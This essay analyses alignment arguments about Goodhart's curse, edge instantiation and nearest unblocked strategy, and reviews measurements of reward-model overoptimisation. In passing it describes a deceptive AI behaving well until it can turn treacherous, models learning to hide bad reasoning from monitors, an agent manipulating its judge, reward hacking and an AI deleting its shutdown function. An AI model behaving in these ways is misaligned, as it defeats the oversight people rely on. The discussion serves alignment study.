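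So the tests were well worth running, but there is a limit to what we can learn from them, and it depends entirely on the 5% assumed at the start. Danaher's worry keeps some force here, because once good behaviour stops counting as evidence, the conclusion depends on the starting estimate alone, and people disagree enormously about that estimate.

Danaher developed the worry into a paper, which he summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. It compares the treacherous turn to sceptical theism, the view that apparent evils may serve divine purposes beyond human understanding. He argues that accepting either idea severely limits what anyone can claim to know. The reply on Arbital is that the two are very different. A con man has an obvious reason to cultivate a warm handshake, so anyone who suspects a con would expect one, whereas nobody who started from the idea of a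 benevolent God would have predicted smallpox. That seems right about the two explanations, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many AI systems are deceptive.

The con-man reply covers only deception. A system that isn't hiding anything may also pass every test, because the tests never offer it y. Testers can address this by putting the system in a simulation with more money, more tools or fewer restrictions and watching what it picks. A deceptive system defeats this test if it recognises the simulation, but an honest one doesn't, so Danaher's objection is stronger against "more options, more problems" than against the treacherous turn. As with Schmidhuber's compression proposal, though, testers can't simulate options that nobody has thought of.

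Yudkowsky allows for other kinds of evidence. He suggests monitoring a system's reasoning and recording it in a log that can't be erased, to catch the system's first intention to conceal anything before it learns how to conceal that intention.

### From Arbital to the 2025 book

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a numbered list of "lethalities", his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He says there that he would accept a powerful but imperfectly aligned system if it could do something useful enough and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

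He uses that proviso to support step 4. A weak system may be safe, but it can't stop a less careful group from building a dangerous one a few months later. In his view, somebody has to build a system powerful enough to prevent that, so the policy space must widen to include dangerous options. A reader who thinks laws or treaties could prevent it instead has less reason to accept this step.

The three claims appear in the list as parts of a larger case. Yudkowsky writes that problems developers suppress with a first patch may come back at a higher level of intelligence. He also argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly and then maximised them would choose the options they rate wrongly. He applies the same reasoning to monitoring, arguing that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for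 better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. This weakens his earlier suggestion about logs, at least when developers train on what the logs reveal.

Another point in the list changes step 1. Training a system on a score, even an exact one, doesn't ensure that the system pursues that score. His example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. So there are two gaps, one between V and the training score and another between that score and whatever the trained system pursues. U in the six steps has to be what the trained system pursues, and the developers may not know what that is.

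Maier and colleagues reject the related belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will behave in a way that maximises it. They call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and reject it because, as noted earlier, training never satisfies its objective perfectly. Yudkowsky's claim is stronger, since a model could fit its training score imperfectly without pursuing some other goal.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". The claim is therefore about what training produces, and the book devotes a chapter to comparing training with natural selection. Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can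 deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding might keep working far beyond it.

The book's online supplement restates the move from good behaviour now to harm later. Its page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* says that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could act that way for many reasons, including ones that won't end well. This argument doesn't depend on a score, a maximum or a patch. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* page lists the questions the chapter addresses, such as whether AIs would keep humans as trading partners or leave Earth alone because the universe is so large. These questions are about what a system with alien goals would do to people, which is closer to step 6 than to the three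 claims.

The 2025 case therefore keeps the outline of the six steps but relies much less on the picture of programmers who write a score and patch it. As a result, it fits current training methods better, but evidence for Goodhart's curse supports it less directly.

Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fills in the book's missing step with an engineering analogy. It compares the problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in tests. NASA's Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its designers didn't anticipate. The analogy captures step 4 but understates step 5. A lander encounters whatever conditions Mars has, while a search on U selects the untested options with the highest scores, and these are more likely than most to be errors.

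Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics of AI development have no standard argument for others to answer. They chose the book because it is the closest thing to a canonical case, and they say its title would lead readers to expect it to be filled with evidence. Most of what the earlier sections reported about the six steps was theorems, constructed examples and analogies. These can show that a step is possible and under what conditions, but step 5 also needs evidence about the systems people actually train.

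### Christiano's reply: don't build it that way

Step 5 assumes that the system takes the option with the highest U, or something close to it. Christiano questioned this in the comments on the Arbital article on nearest unblocked strategy. He found the article's reasoning basically sensible but read it as a *reductio*, an argument against building such a system at all. He wrote that anyone who wants to maximise something that nobody can define explicitly will have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. A score with ad hoc penalties is only one example of a bad definition.

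Christiano suggested that much of the disagreement was about how to talk about such problems. If a design would fail for many reasons, he tends to say that he doesn't expect a given problem to matter, because nobody sensible will use the design, while Yudkowsky tends to say that the problem is serious. Christiano thought that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may often mean the same thing he does. They may hear a warning about agents with explicit goals and conclude that advanced AI won't consist of such agents.

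Yudkowsky suggested that the sharper disagreement was over whether the advanced agents that matter will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and guessed that Christiano would disagree and point to approval-directed agents, which Christiano had proposed as an alternative to agents with a goal of their own. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that, once someone worked out the design in more detail, it would turn out to contain a maximisation.

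The agent described here already maximizes, because it takes the action rated "most highly", but the set of actions it chooses from can vary. If the agent chooses between ten buttons, the overseer can check all ten ratings, so there is little room for a badly overrated action. If an action can be three paragraphs of text, there are more actions than anyone could read, and some might earn a high rating by misleading the overseer. The disagreement is therefore partly about how rich the set of actions has to be before the agent is useful.

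### Turner's objection: nobody has to search for errors

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky about approval-directed agents with rich actions but draws a different lesson in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), an essay with Garrett Baker on Turner's website, TurnTrout. An adversarial input makes a judge or a program give a wrong answer. One example is a plan that its evaluator mistakenly rates highly.

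The essay describes a mother who wants her son to work hard and can choose between two versions of him: "evaluation-child", who cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard, and "value-child", who cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives better ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give him the highest possible rating for anything. Value-child would have no reason to use such an argument, because persuading her wouldn't get any work done.

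Turner argues that the first child's motive makes him look for his mother's mistakes. He thinks many alignment proposals create this motive by having an AI look for plans that some judge will rate highly, in the hope that the judge is too good to fool. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an AI about as intelligent as the one it judges.

The essay also challenges the role of complex values in step 1. If complexity were the main obstacle, it should be much easier to build a safe judge for simple goals such as moving one strawberry or petting dogs. Turner thinks a superintelligent planner would fool those judges too. In a follow-up on TurnTrout, he compares two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white diamonds. Their goals differ, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that wanted high estimates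 of its diamond production might make no diamonds. On this account, the kind of difference between U and V matters more than its size.

Planning doesn't by itself turn a person into evaluation-child. Someone might think of five ways to spend the day with a brother and choose whichever sounds most fun. The rating helps them choose, but it isn't what they want, and they don't want to find the plan that would trick them into giving the highest rating. In the follow-up's school example, value-child never ranks every possible plan. He notices that talking about video games will distract him in maths, so he makes an excuse and leaves his friends.

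Turner also thinks a clever agent would be foolish to pursue its own goals by ranking every plan. The agent would spend computing power on plans that would only mislead it, and then more on defending itself from them. This is his answer to the worry that a system that maximises will outcompete one that doesn't.

Goodhart's curse doesn't depend on motives, though. The proof in Ben-Haim's notes assumes only that somebody chose the option with the highest estimate. Value-child compares plans too, so on average he will be disappointed in the ones he picks. Turner accepts this and says the effect comes in degrees. When Turner compares three research directions, a bad mood may make him pass over the most promising one, but he doesn't expect such a mistake to kill him. He also concedes that someone could fool value-child by deliberately feeding him misleading information.

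Two things therefore protect value-child. He considers relatively few plans, and the process that suggests them doesn't search for his errors. The first protection weakens as he becomes able to consider more plans. The second could last, but it depends on how capable minds come up with ideas, and Turner says his account of that is speculative. His argument shows that a planner needn't search for errors in its own judgement, but not that the planners people build will avoid doing so.

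Turner makes a more personal argument in a dialogue with an imaginary Yudkowsky on TurnTrout. Turner's brother presumably cares about him imperfectly. If strong optimisation ruined everything that an imperfect set of values left out, a superintelligent brother would create a future that Turner hated. Turner doesn't believe this would happen. He also doesn't believe he would create such a future for his brother, because he could foresee that outcome and avoid becoming someone who would cause it.

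The imaginary Yudkowsky replies that evolution shaped care for relatives over many generations, and that humans don't search hard enough to run into the worst forms of the curse. Turner answers that the point about evolution explains where the care came from but not why it holds up so well in a modern environment. He now considers the dialogue somewhat confused, and he doesn't claim that Yudkowsky would endorse the imaginary replies.

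If Turner's intuition about his brother is right, the example counts against the claim that any imperfection is fatal. But nobody has seen a brother with that much power, and introspection is a poor guide to what a much more capable mind would do. An ordinary brother can also ask what Turner wants and accept the answer, so Turner may be picturing someone who keeps correcting his idea of what is good for Turner. The system in the six steps, by contrast, has a fixed score and resists correction.

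### Selection in training and sampling

Turner's objection concerns what a finished agent wants. He says he isn't criticising the use of ratings in training, where a reward changes the agent without necessarily becoming its goal. But training also selects for behaviour that is rated highly. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a helper model is more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the signal on which developers train the main system, and less likely when the training objective is largely independent of the helper's output.

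A model might use a loophole by chance in one answer out of 1,000. The loophole adds 20 points, and all other answers score the same. Developers then train the model to maximise its average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the penalty described in the section on Goodhart's curse. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of using the loophole by e^(20/β).

| Penalty weight β | Answers that use the loophole after training |
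|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 96% |

The model never had to look for the loophole or want a high score. Its accidental successes became habits because they earned more points.

Picking the best of several samples has a similar effect without any training. With the original model, the chance that at least one answer uses the loophole is about 1% in a batch of 10, 10% in a batch of 100 and 63% in a batch of 1,000. A rater who keeps only the top answer will pick the loophole whenever it appears. Choosing among finished models by test score adds another round of selection. So an overrated option can be selected through planning, training or sampling, and showing that the agent itself isn't a maximiser addresses only planning.

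Steps 1 to 3 still apply almost unchanged even if selection happens only during training and the finished model follows its habits without comparing large numbers of plans. The training score still has errors, the model learns to exploit the ones it encounters, and penalties remove only the behaviour that developers have found. Training against visible misbehaviour may even favour misbehaviour that developers can't see.

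Step 5 loses much of its support. When the model meets new options after training, nothing ranks them by U, so there is no special reason to expect it to choose the most overrated one. Its behaviour depends on how its habits carry over. It may still behave badly, as a driver may when using habits from one country in another, but the cause would be poor generalisation rather than selecting the maximum of U. The argument for edge instantiation is weakened most. A planner could choose to make molecular smiley faces without ever having made them, but training can reward only what a model does, and no model will make them by accident during training.

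Step 5 could return in two ways. First, developers may train each new generation on longer tasks with more tools, which amounts to a new search over a wider space. They could inspect the results after each generation, so the argument would need a large jump between generations or a fault that their inspections miss. Second, training on difficult tasks might produce a model that plans, as Yudkowsky expects, because planning helps with such tasks. The model would then search for plans that serve whatever goals its training left it with, and Turner's question of whether those goals refer to diamonds or to somebody's rating of diamonds would matter a great deal.

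Developers can also supply the missing search themselves by asking a model for a thousand plans and carrying out the one that a rater scores highest. Even if value-child wrote every plan in good faith, the highest-scoring plan would still tend to be one that the rater overrates.

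## Is this one argument or several?

Step 5 of that argument, in which a more capable system picks a harmful extreme that no patch covers, uses all three claims. Arbital doesn't settle how the three relate. Its article on context disasters calls edge instantiation "a special case of Goodhart's Curse", because a function's most extreme values often lie at a corner of the space of options. Its article on edge instantiation treats it as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, with the nearest-unblocked pattern.

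The reader who asked on Arbital whether edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima differ suggested instead that unforeseen maxima are the cases of edge instantiation in which the option at the edge scores much higher than anything the programmers had in mind. The definition of an unforeseen maximum doesn't support this, because it only requires the option to score higher in U, by any amount.

Other passages treat the claims as separate problems. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse mentions other difficulties that the curse "exacerbates", which suggests that they are distinct from it. The article on nearest unblocked strategy mentions neither of the other two claims. Later writers, however, have tended to merge them. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a forum post about spotting bad plans, treats edge instantiation as basically the same phenomenon as Goodhart's law. *Defeating Goodhart and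 the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) offers a joint solution to the two problems in its title.

### One inequality behind all three

The best case for treating the three as one argument is a short proof. The section on overestimates used its result to bound how much a searcher can lose by trusting a proxy, but the result can also be read as describing which errors the search selects. Let g be the proxy error, U − V. Let x be the option with the highest U and v the option with the highest V, both within the system's policy space.

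1. U(x) ≥ U(v), because x has the highest U.
2. V(x) + g(x) ≥ V(v) + g(v), because U = V + g for every option.
3. g(x) − g(v) ≥ V(v) − V(x), after subtracting V(x) and g(v) from both sides.
4. V(v) − V(x) ≥ 0, because v has the highest V.

So g(x) is at least as large as g(v). The proxy overrates the chosen option, relative to the best option, by at least the amount of V lost by choosing it. The overrating is only relative, since a proxy could underrate every option and still satisfy the inequality.

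In the step-tracker example, x is clipping the tracker to the dog and v is swimming. The error is 20,000 for the dog and −8,000 for swimming, a gap of 28,000. The loss in V is 8,000, much less than that gap.

All three claims seem to follow from the inequality. Goodhart's curse is the inequality, if "seeks out upward divergence" means picking an option that U overrates relative to v. Edge instantiation is the case where x lies at an extreme. Nearest unblocked strategy is the case where the designers have added a penalty, and the inequality still applies because U with a penalty is also a score.

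To check the last case, let P be the penalty and U′ = U + P the patched score. The new proxy error is g′ = U′ − V = g + P. If x′ is the option with the highest U′, the same four steps give

g′(x′) − g′(v) ≥ V(v) − V(x′) ≥ 0.

The proof works for any U, however many penalties the designers have added. If the penalty covers neither x′ nor v, then P is zero for both, and the inequality also holds with the original error g. In that case, the original proxy already overrated the substitute relative to the best option, and the patch left that error unchanged.

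If the penalty covers v, the original error may not be the cause. Suppose a ban on giving people psychoactive drugs also covers medicines that a good hospital uses. The patch may then underrate the best plan, and a worse plan may win only for that reason. The programmers in Yudkowsky's heroin story run into this problem when they penalise giving people happiness drugs without consent. They have to adjust the patch so that the AI doesn't try to shut down "at least the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals".

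### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality gives no minimum for the harm. The gap in errors is exactly the sum of two differences:

g(x) − g(v) = [U(x) − U(v)] + [V(v) − V(x)].

A large gap can therefore come entirely from U. Suppose someone is choosing between two equally healthy walks, and their tracker counts every step of one walk twice. They pick that walk, and the tracker overcounts their steps by thousands, but they are no less healthy than if they had picked the other.

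Arbital uses a separate premise to argue that the loss will be large. According to the "fragile value" thesis, V has a narrow peak among the outcomes that a superintelligence could bring about. Someone could accept the inequality but reject this premise, and would then expect powerful systems to choose overrated options that are only slightly worse than the best.

The inequality is also symmetric in U and V. Swapping them gives the same result for a search on V, which picks an option that V overrates relative to U. But Yudkowsky sees an important asymmetry between a proxy and the thing it stands for. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only a 10³⁰th of the number possible, whereas maximizing smiles would produce tiny molecular faces and no happiness. He considers this asymmetry, which the inequality can't express, a hint about the unknown conditions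 for Goodhart's curse.

The inequality also doesn't determine where x lies. We can write each option's U and V on a card and lay the cards on a table with similar options side by side. If we then shuffle the cards and lay them out again, every option keeps its scores, so x and v are the same cards as before and all four steps of the proof still hold. But x may have moved from the edge of the table to the middle, and the option with the next-highest U may have moved from beside x to the opposite corner. Because the inequality holds however the cards are arranged, it can't imply that x is extreme or that its replacement is similar to it.

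Even Goodhart's curse includes a claim that doesn't follow from the inequality. Yudkowsky expects the overestimate to grow as a search covers more options, but extra options can also remove the gap. If a new option beats all the others on both U and V, then x and v are both that option, and the gap is zero. Whether larger searches usually make things worse depends on how the errors are distributed, as the results on normal and heavy-tailed errors showed.

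The forum post *All I know is Goodhart* shows that merely knowing a proxy may be wrong doesn't give an agent a reason to stop maximizing it. In what the post calls the simplest version of Goodhart's law, an agent knows only that its proxy may differ from the true utility, and that each possible difference is as likely as its exact opposite. For example, a proxy might give 10 points to one option and 8 to another, with each score equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 too low. The possible errors cancel out on average, so the agent should still take the option with 10 points. It would need more information about the errors to have a reason to choose differently.

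Two claims can share a formula and still be distinct, as is true of two concepts on Arbital. Yudkowsky calls his formula for the simplest kind of context disaster "isomorphic" to the one for an unforeseen maximum, since both compare the best option in a narrow set with the best in a wider one. But he keeps the concepts separate. In a context disaster, people have watched a system behave well and then given it more options, whereas in an unforeseen maximum, the programmers may have seen no behaviour and only reasoned that the goal sounds safe. These mistakes call for different evidence, as do the three claims here.

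### Each failure on its own

If the claims are separate, each failure should be able to happen without the others.

Noisy scores are enough to cause overestimation. In the earlier example of ten equally good options, the highest estimate was 1.54 too high on average, even though the options had no edge and no measure of how near one was to another. If someone forbids that option, the next-highest estimate is 1.00 too high on average, and the one after that is 0.66 too high. Neither replacement resembles the option it replaces any more than the remaining options do.

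An extreme outcome can occur without noise in the proxy. In the earlier budget example, spending everything on one of the two goods gave the highest score. The proxy already counted that good exactly, so better measurement wouldn't have helped. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a more general result, which Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. Under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

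Someone who sees a single argument here can correctly reply that the budget proxy has an error, so the inequality covers this case too. At the extreme, U is 10 and V is 0, so g is 10, while g is 0 at the best split. But the top-scoring option can be extreme even if U = V everywhere. The score and the constraints determine where the optimum lies, and the error determines whether people object to it.

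Readers of *Detect Goodhart and shut down* debated a version of this point. One said there was no principled distinction between a clever, unexpected solution and a plan that exploits a badly specified goal, and that people use the first description when they are happy with the result and the second when they aren't. The reply was that the distinction is structural, because only the bad plan exploits a difference between the specified goal and the actual one. Both points seem right. Someone who looks only at the plan and the specified goal can see that the plan is unusual, but needs information about V to find out whether it is bad.

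Rerouting can happen without noise or an extreme. Suppose someone walking to the station wants the fastest route. The route through the park takes 10 minutes, the path along the park's fence takes 11, and the ring road takes 20. The council closes the park to reseed the lawn, so the walker takes the path by the fence. The walker's times are exact, the path is ordinary, and the new lawn is safe. The next-fastest route is close to the closed one because paths that run side by side take similar times.

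An agent that meets an obstacle may also remove it, which isn't a nearby option. In an earlier example, the AI deleted its shutdown function without misjudging anything.

A commenter on *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* suggests that the noisy and exact cases share a mechanism, in which a search exploits whatever is flexible. When the estimates are noisy, the search exploits the noise, which takes almost any value if there are enough options. When the score is exact, the search exploits the input. It can keep adjusting an image, for example, until the score is high. This is a helpful way to think about search, but noise in the score and flexibility in the input are different properties of a system. A designer can learn little from measuring the noise about how many ways there are to alter the input.

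### Is a ban just another proxy?

The park example may look too easy, because the council's ban covered everything the council wanted to prevent. Christiano argues on Arbital that a score with ad hoc penalties is just another poor proxy for what people value, which suggests a stronger case for treating these as one argument. A ban on giving people heroin is a proxy for a broader ban that nobody has managed to write down, and that broader ban would also cover cocaine. When the AI switches to cocaine, it is exploiting an error in the written ban, just as it might exploit an error in any other score.

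This argument works for every harmful substitute. If the substitute gets a higher patched score than v but is worse according to V, the patched score overrates it relative to v. To that extent, harmful rerouting is a case of Goodhart's curse.

Calling a ban a proxy doesn't explain why the search would replace the banned option with a similar one. Suppose the ban misses two bad options. One scores 98 points and is very similar to the banned option, and the other scores 99 and is completely different. The search picks the one that scores 99. Both omissions are errors in the ban, so the proxy description applies equally to each. Expecting the similar option to win requires a further assumption about how scores vary between neighbouring options.

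The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offers a reason. The AI was attempting the banned behaviour before it was banned, so that behaviour probably had a high score by the AI's measure. Some similar behaviours are therefore likely to have high scores too. This follows if similar behaviours tend to have similar scores, which is the smoothness condition from the two-peak example.

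The post's own example may not involve rerouting, though it looks like a search moving to the nearest unblocked option. A cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. More bans follow, each for another kind of vase. The robot gains time by rushing but gains nothing from breaking vases, so it might have broken the blue vase even if nobody had banned anything. In the heroin story, by contrast, the AI turns to cocaine because it can no longer use heroin.

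A repeated failure after a patch fits both explanations, so telling them apart would require running the robot with and without the first ban. If it broke blue vases equally often in both cases, the ban was too narrow. If it broke more of them with the ban, perhaps because it now steered around the white ones at full speed, the ban redirected the damage.

The gap between a ban's wording and its intent also depends on who receives it. A commenter on the post imagines a grandfather shouting at a child who breaks a white vase while sweeping the shop. The grandfather's words are as narrow as the robot's first patch, but the child treats them as evidence of what he wants, and so doesn't conclude that it is fine to break the rest of the stock.

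### Garrabrant's three levels

Scott Garrabrant's *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017) divides the problem differently, sorting the curse's mechanisms by how optimising a proxy breaks its link with V.

Level 1 is regression to the mean, the mechanism behind the optimizer's curse.

At level 2, U and V may be closely correlated across all options but not among those with the highest U, so optimisation removes the correlation. In Garrabrant's example, U is a whole number chosen at random from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. Their correlation is 0.994. The table shows the effect of drawing several numbers with replacement and keeping the largest.

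| Numbers drawn | Average U of the largest | Average V of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 499 |
| 10 | 909 | 900 |
| 30 | 968 | 939 |
| 100 | 991 | 895 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A single bad option among 1,001 barely affects the correlation, but a thorough search is almost certain to find it. There is no noise here, and the bad option is at the end of the range, so this is both Goodhart's curse and a simple version of edge instantiation.

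Banning 1,000 fixes the problem completely, however, because the search moves to 999, which is both the nearest unblocked option and the best one by V. The example has overestimation, an extreme and a move to a neighbour, but the third claim's warning about patches fails because the harmful region is a single number.

Garrabrant also gives a smoother example of level 2. U and V are two correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution, but only options inside a large circle are possible. A moderate search finds options that are good by both measures. An enormous search ends up near the point of the circle where U is highest and V is zero. If the circle has a radius of 10, U is 10 at that point, and accepting a U of 9.95 would allow V to be about 1. Near the maximum, a very small reduction in U allows a noticeable gain in V, but a search that considers only U does not take V into account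 when choosing between these options.

At level 3, another agent wants something that conflicts with V. If it knows how the searcher will choose, it can make high values of U coincide with what it wants. A programmer whose employer rewards lines of code might write a script that produces thousands of useless lines and spend the day relaxing. Because of level 2, the programmer only needs to distort the relationship between U and V at the highest values of U. Garrabrant places the treacherous turn at level 3, with U standing for doing what people want during training and V for doing so forever.

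### The later four types

Garrabrant later replaced the levels with four types, which Manheim and Garrabrant set out more formally. One of these, *regressional* Goodhart, is level 1. They call it unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal in the tail.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selecting for the measure leads to unusual situations where the measure's relationship with the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the true relationship is V = U − U³/10,000, but people have observed values of U only up to 10. U and V differ by at most 0.1 in that range, so "V equals U" fits the data well. But V peaks at about 38 when U is 58, then falls back to 0 when U reaches 100. Another cause is a change in the underlying process. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed is different above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

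*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone's actions change the relationship itself. A developer may know exactly how windy a site is, but building many windmills there slows the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this requires no uncertainty or false belief about the original relationship. The simplest form is metric manipulation, where someone sets the measure directly, such as a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything.

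*Adversarial* Goodhart covers cases involving agents with other goals. It includes "cobra effects", named after a story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator adds an incentive to an agent's existing goal, and the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator hadn't considered.

The three Arbital claims fit these categories unevenly. Goodhart's curse falls under several of them. Yudkowsky's examples of auctions and noisy estimates are regressional, but the mistakes of definition that worry him most are usually extremal or causal.

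Edge instantiation is closest to extremal Goodhart, but extremal Goodhart is about extreme values of the measure, while edge instantiation is about an extreme position in the policy space. In the cauldron story, the machine's behaviour becomes very strange when it floods the room for a tiny gain in its chance of success. Other standard examples look more like metric manipulation. A machine that selected the people who smiled most would probably find many happy ones, but one that pins up people's lips sets the measure directly, so the ordinary link between happiness and smiling no longer applies.

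Nearest unblocked strategy fits the types worst, because they describe how a measure and a goal diverge, while it compares what a system does before and after a ban. The closest match is the cobra effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure, which has the same form as Yudkowsky's Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. In both, someone who doesn't fully share an agent's goal corrects the agent by adding a term to that goal. But the cobra effect formula doesn't imply that the new behaviour will resemble the old.

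### What each claim needs

Under all three claims, harm requires U to rank some option above v even though that option is worse by V. This shared condition makes them one argument, but only in a weak sense, because almost any case of a system doing the wrong thing well meets it. The claims' more specific predictions rest on different premises.

| Premise | Goodhart's curse | Edge instantiation | Nearest unblocked strategy |
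|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, or the tail of the error | Noise is enough for overestimates; the tail can decide whether V stops rising | Not needed | Not needed |
| Geometry of the score and constraints | Not needed | Needed to put the optimum at an extreme | Not needed |
| Smoothness of the score | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to make the substitute similar |
| Richness of the domain | Not needed, but gives more chances for error | Needed if the extreme is to surprise the designers | Needed if designers can't list the bad substitutes |
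| Strength of the search | Tends to increase the overestimate | Needed to use up the slack and reach the extreme | Only enough to find a substitute |

Stronger search affects the last two claims differently. It makes the bad extreme more likely in the budget example. But in the two-peak example, only the planner that compared every option jumped to the distant peak, so stronger search can make the next choice *less* like the banned one.

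The table also shows that evidence for one claim gives only limited support to another. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers an expert who normally judges the quality of AI alignment proposals well, with some ordinary error. If a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the commenter expects the expert's opinion to lose all connection to the proposal's quality, and the error not to behave like independent random noise. Someone who carefully measured the expert's usual errors would still know very little about how the expert would rate such a proposal.

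## Do trained systems exploit errors in their scores?

A human expert can't rate millions of proposals, but language model developers often use a program that can score millions of answers. Researchers can select answers more and more strictly by its score and see how the quality of the selected answers changes.

### Reward models and two ways to use them

A reward model predicts people's ratings of answers. Developers usually build one from a language model, changing it to output a single number, or score, for each answer. They then train it on pairs of answers, pushing the score of the answer a person judged better above the other's. The finished reward model supplies U.

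The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes it a little after each batch. Over many steps, the model can end up writing answers it would almost never have written at the start.

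Researchers usually measure how strongly either method has optimized by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only 10.0 for n = 60,000.

### A larger model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the score of a large "gold" reward model to stand in for V. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. These proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and their scores served as U.

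As selection by a proxy got harder, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A gold score of 0 is the original model's average. The constant α controls the early rise, and β controls how strongly the gains shrink and reverse. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that value. In reinforcement learning, it peaks when log d = α/β − 1.

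The table applies the best-of-n formula to two invented proxies. Both have α = 1, but the worse one has twice the β.

| Answers per prompt | Gold score, better proxy (β = 0.2) | Gold score, worse proxy (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the worse proxy, the best batch size is about 12 answers, and picking from a batch of 60,000 gives a worse answer than taking the first one. With the better proxy, the gold score peaks at a batch of about 1,400 and then declines so slowly that it would return to 0 only at about 200 billion.

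Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing batches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on batches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and hard selection reduced those scores less. Both of the formula's constants changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and the improvement came from a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

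A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system always does more damage when optimizing the same score, although they tried only two sizes.

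Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the rise and fall, because with such noise the average gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause of the fall to be *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

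The main limitation of these experiments is that the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. It has the same architecture as the smaller reward models and may share some of their mistakes, so the gold score might not reflect the resulting harm. People's labels can be wrong too. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand that learned from human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. The real gap between U and V could therefore be larger than the one Gao and colleagues measured.

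### What later measurements changed

Developers can also train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation with this method too. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answers. The formula from reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d both fitted well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

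Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried batches of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold score. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

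If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They are less decisive about log M, which fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%) and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain from selection:

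σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

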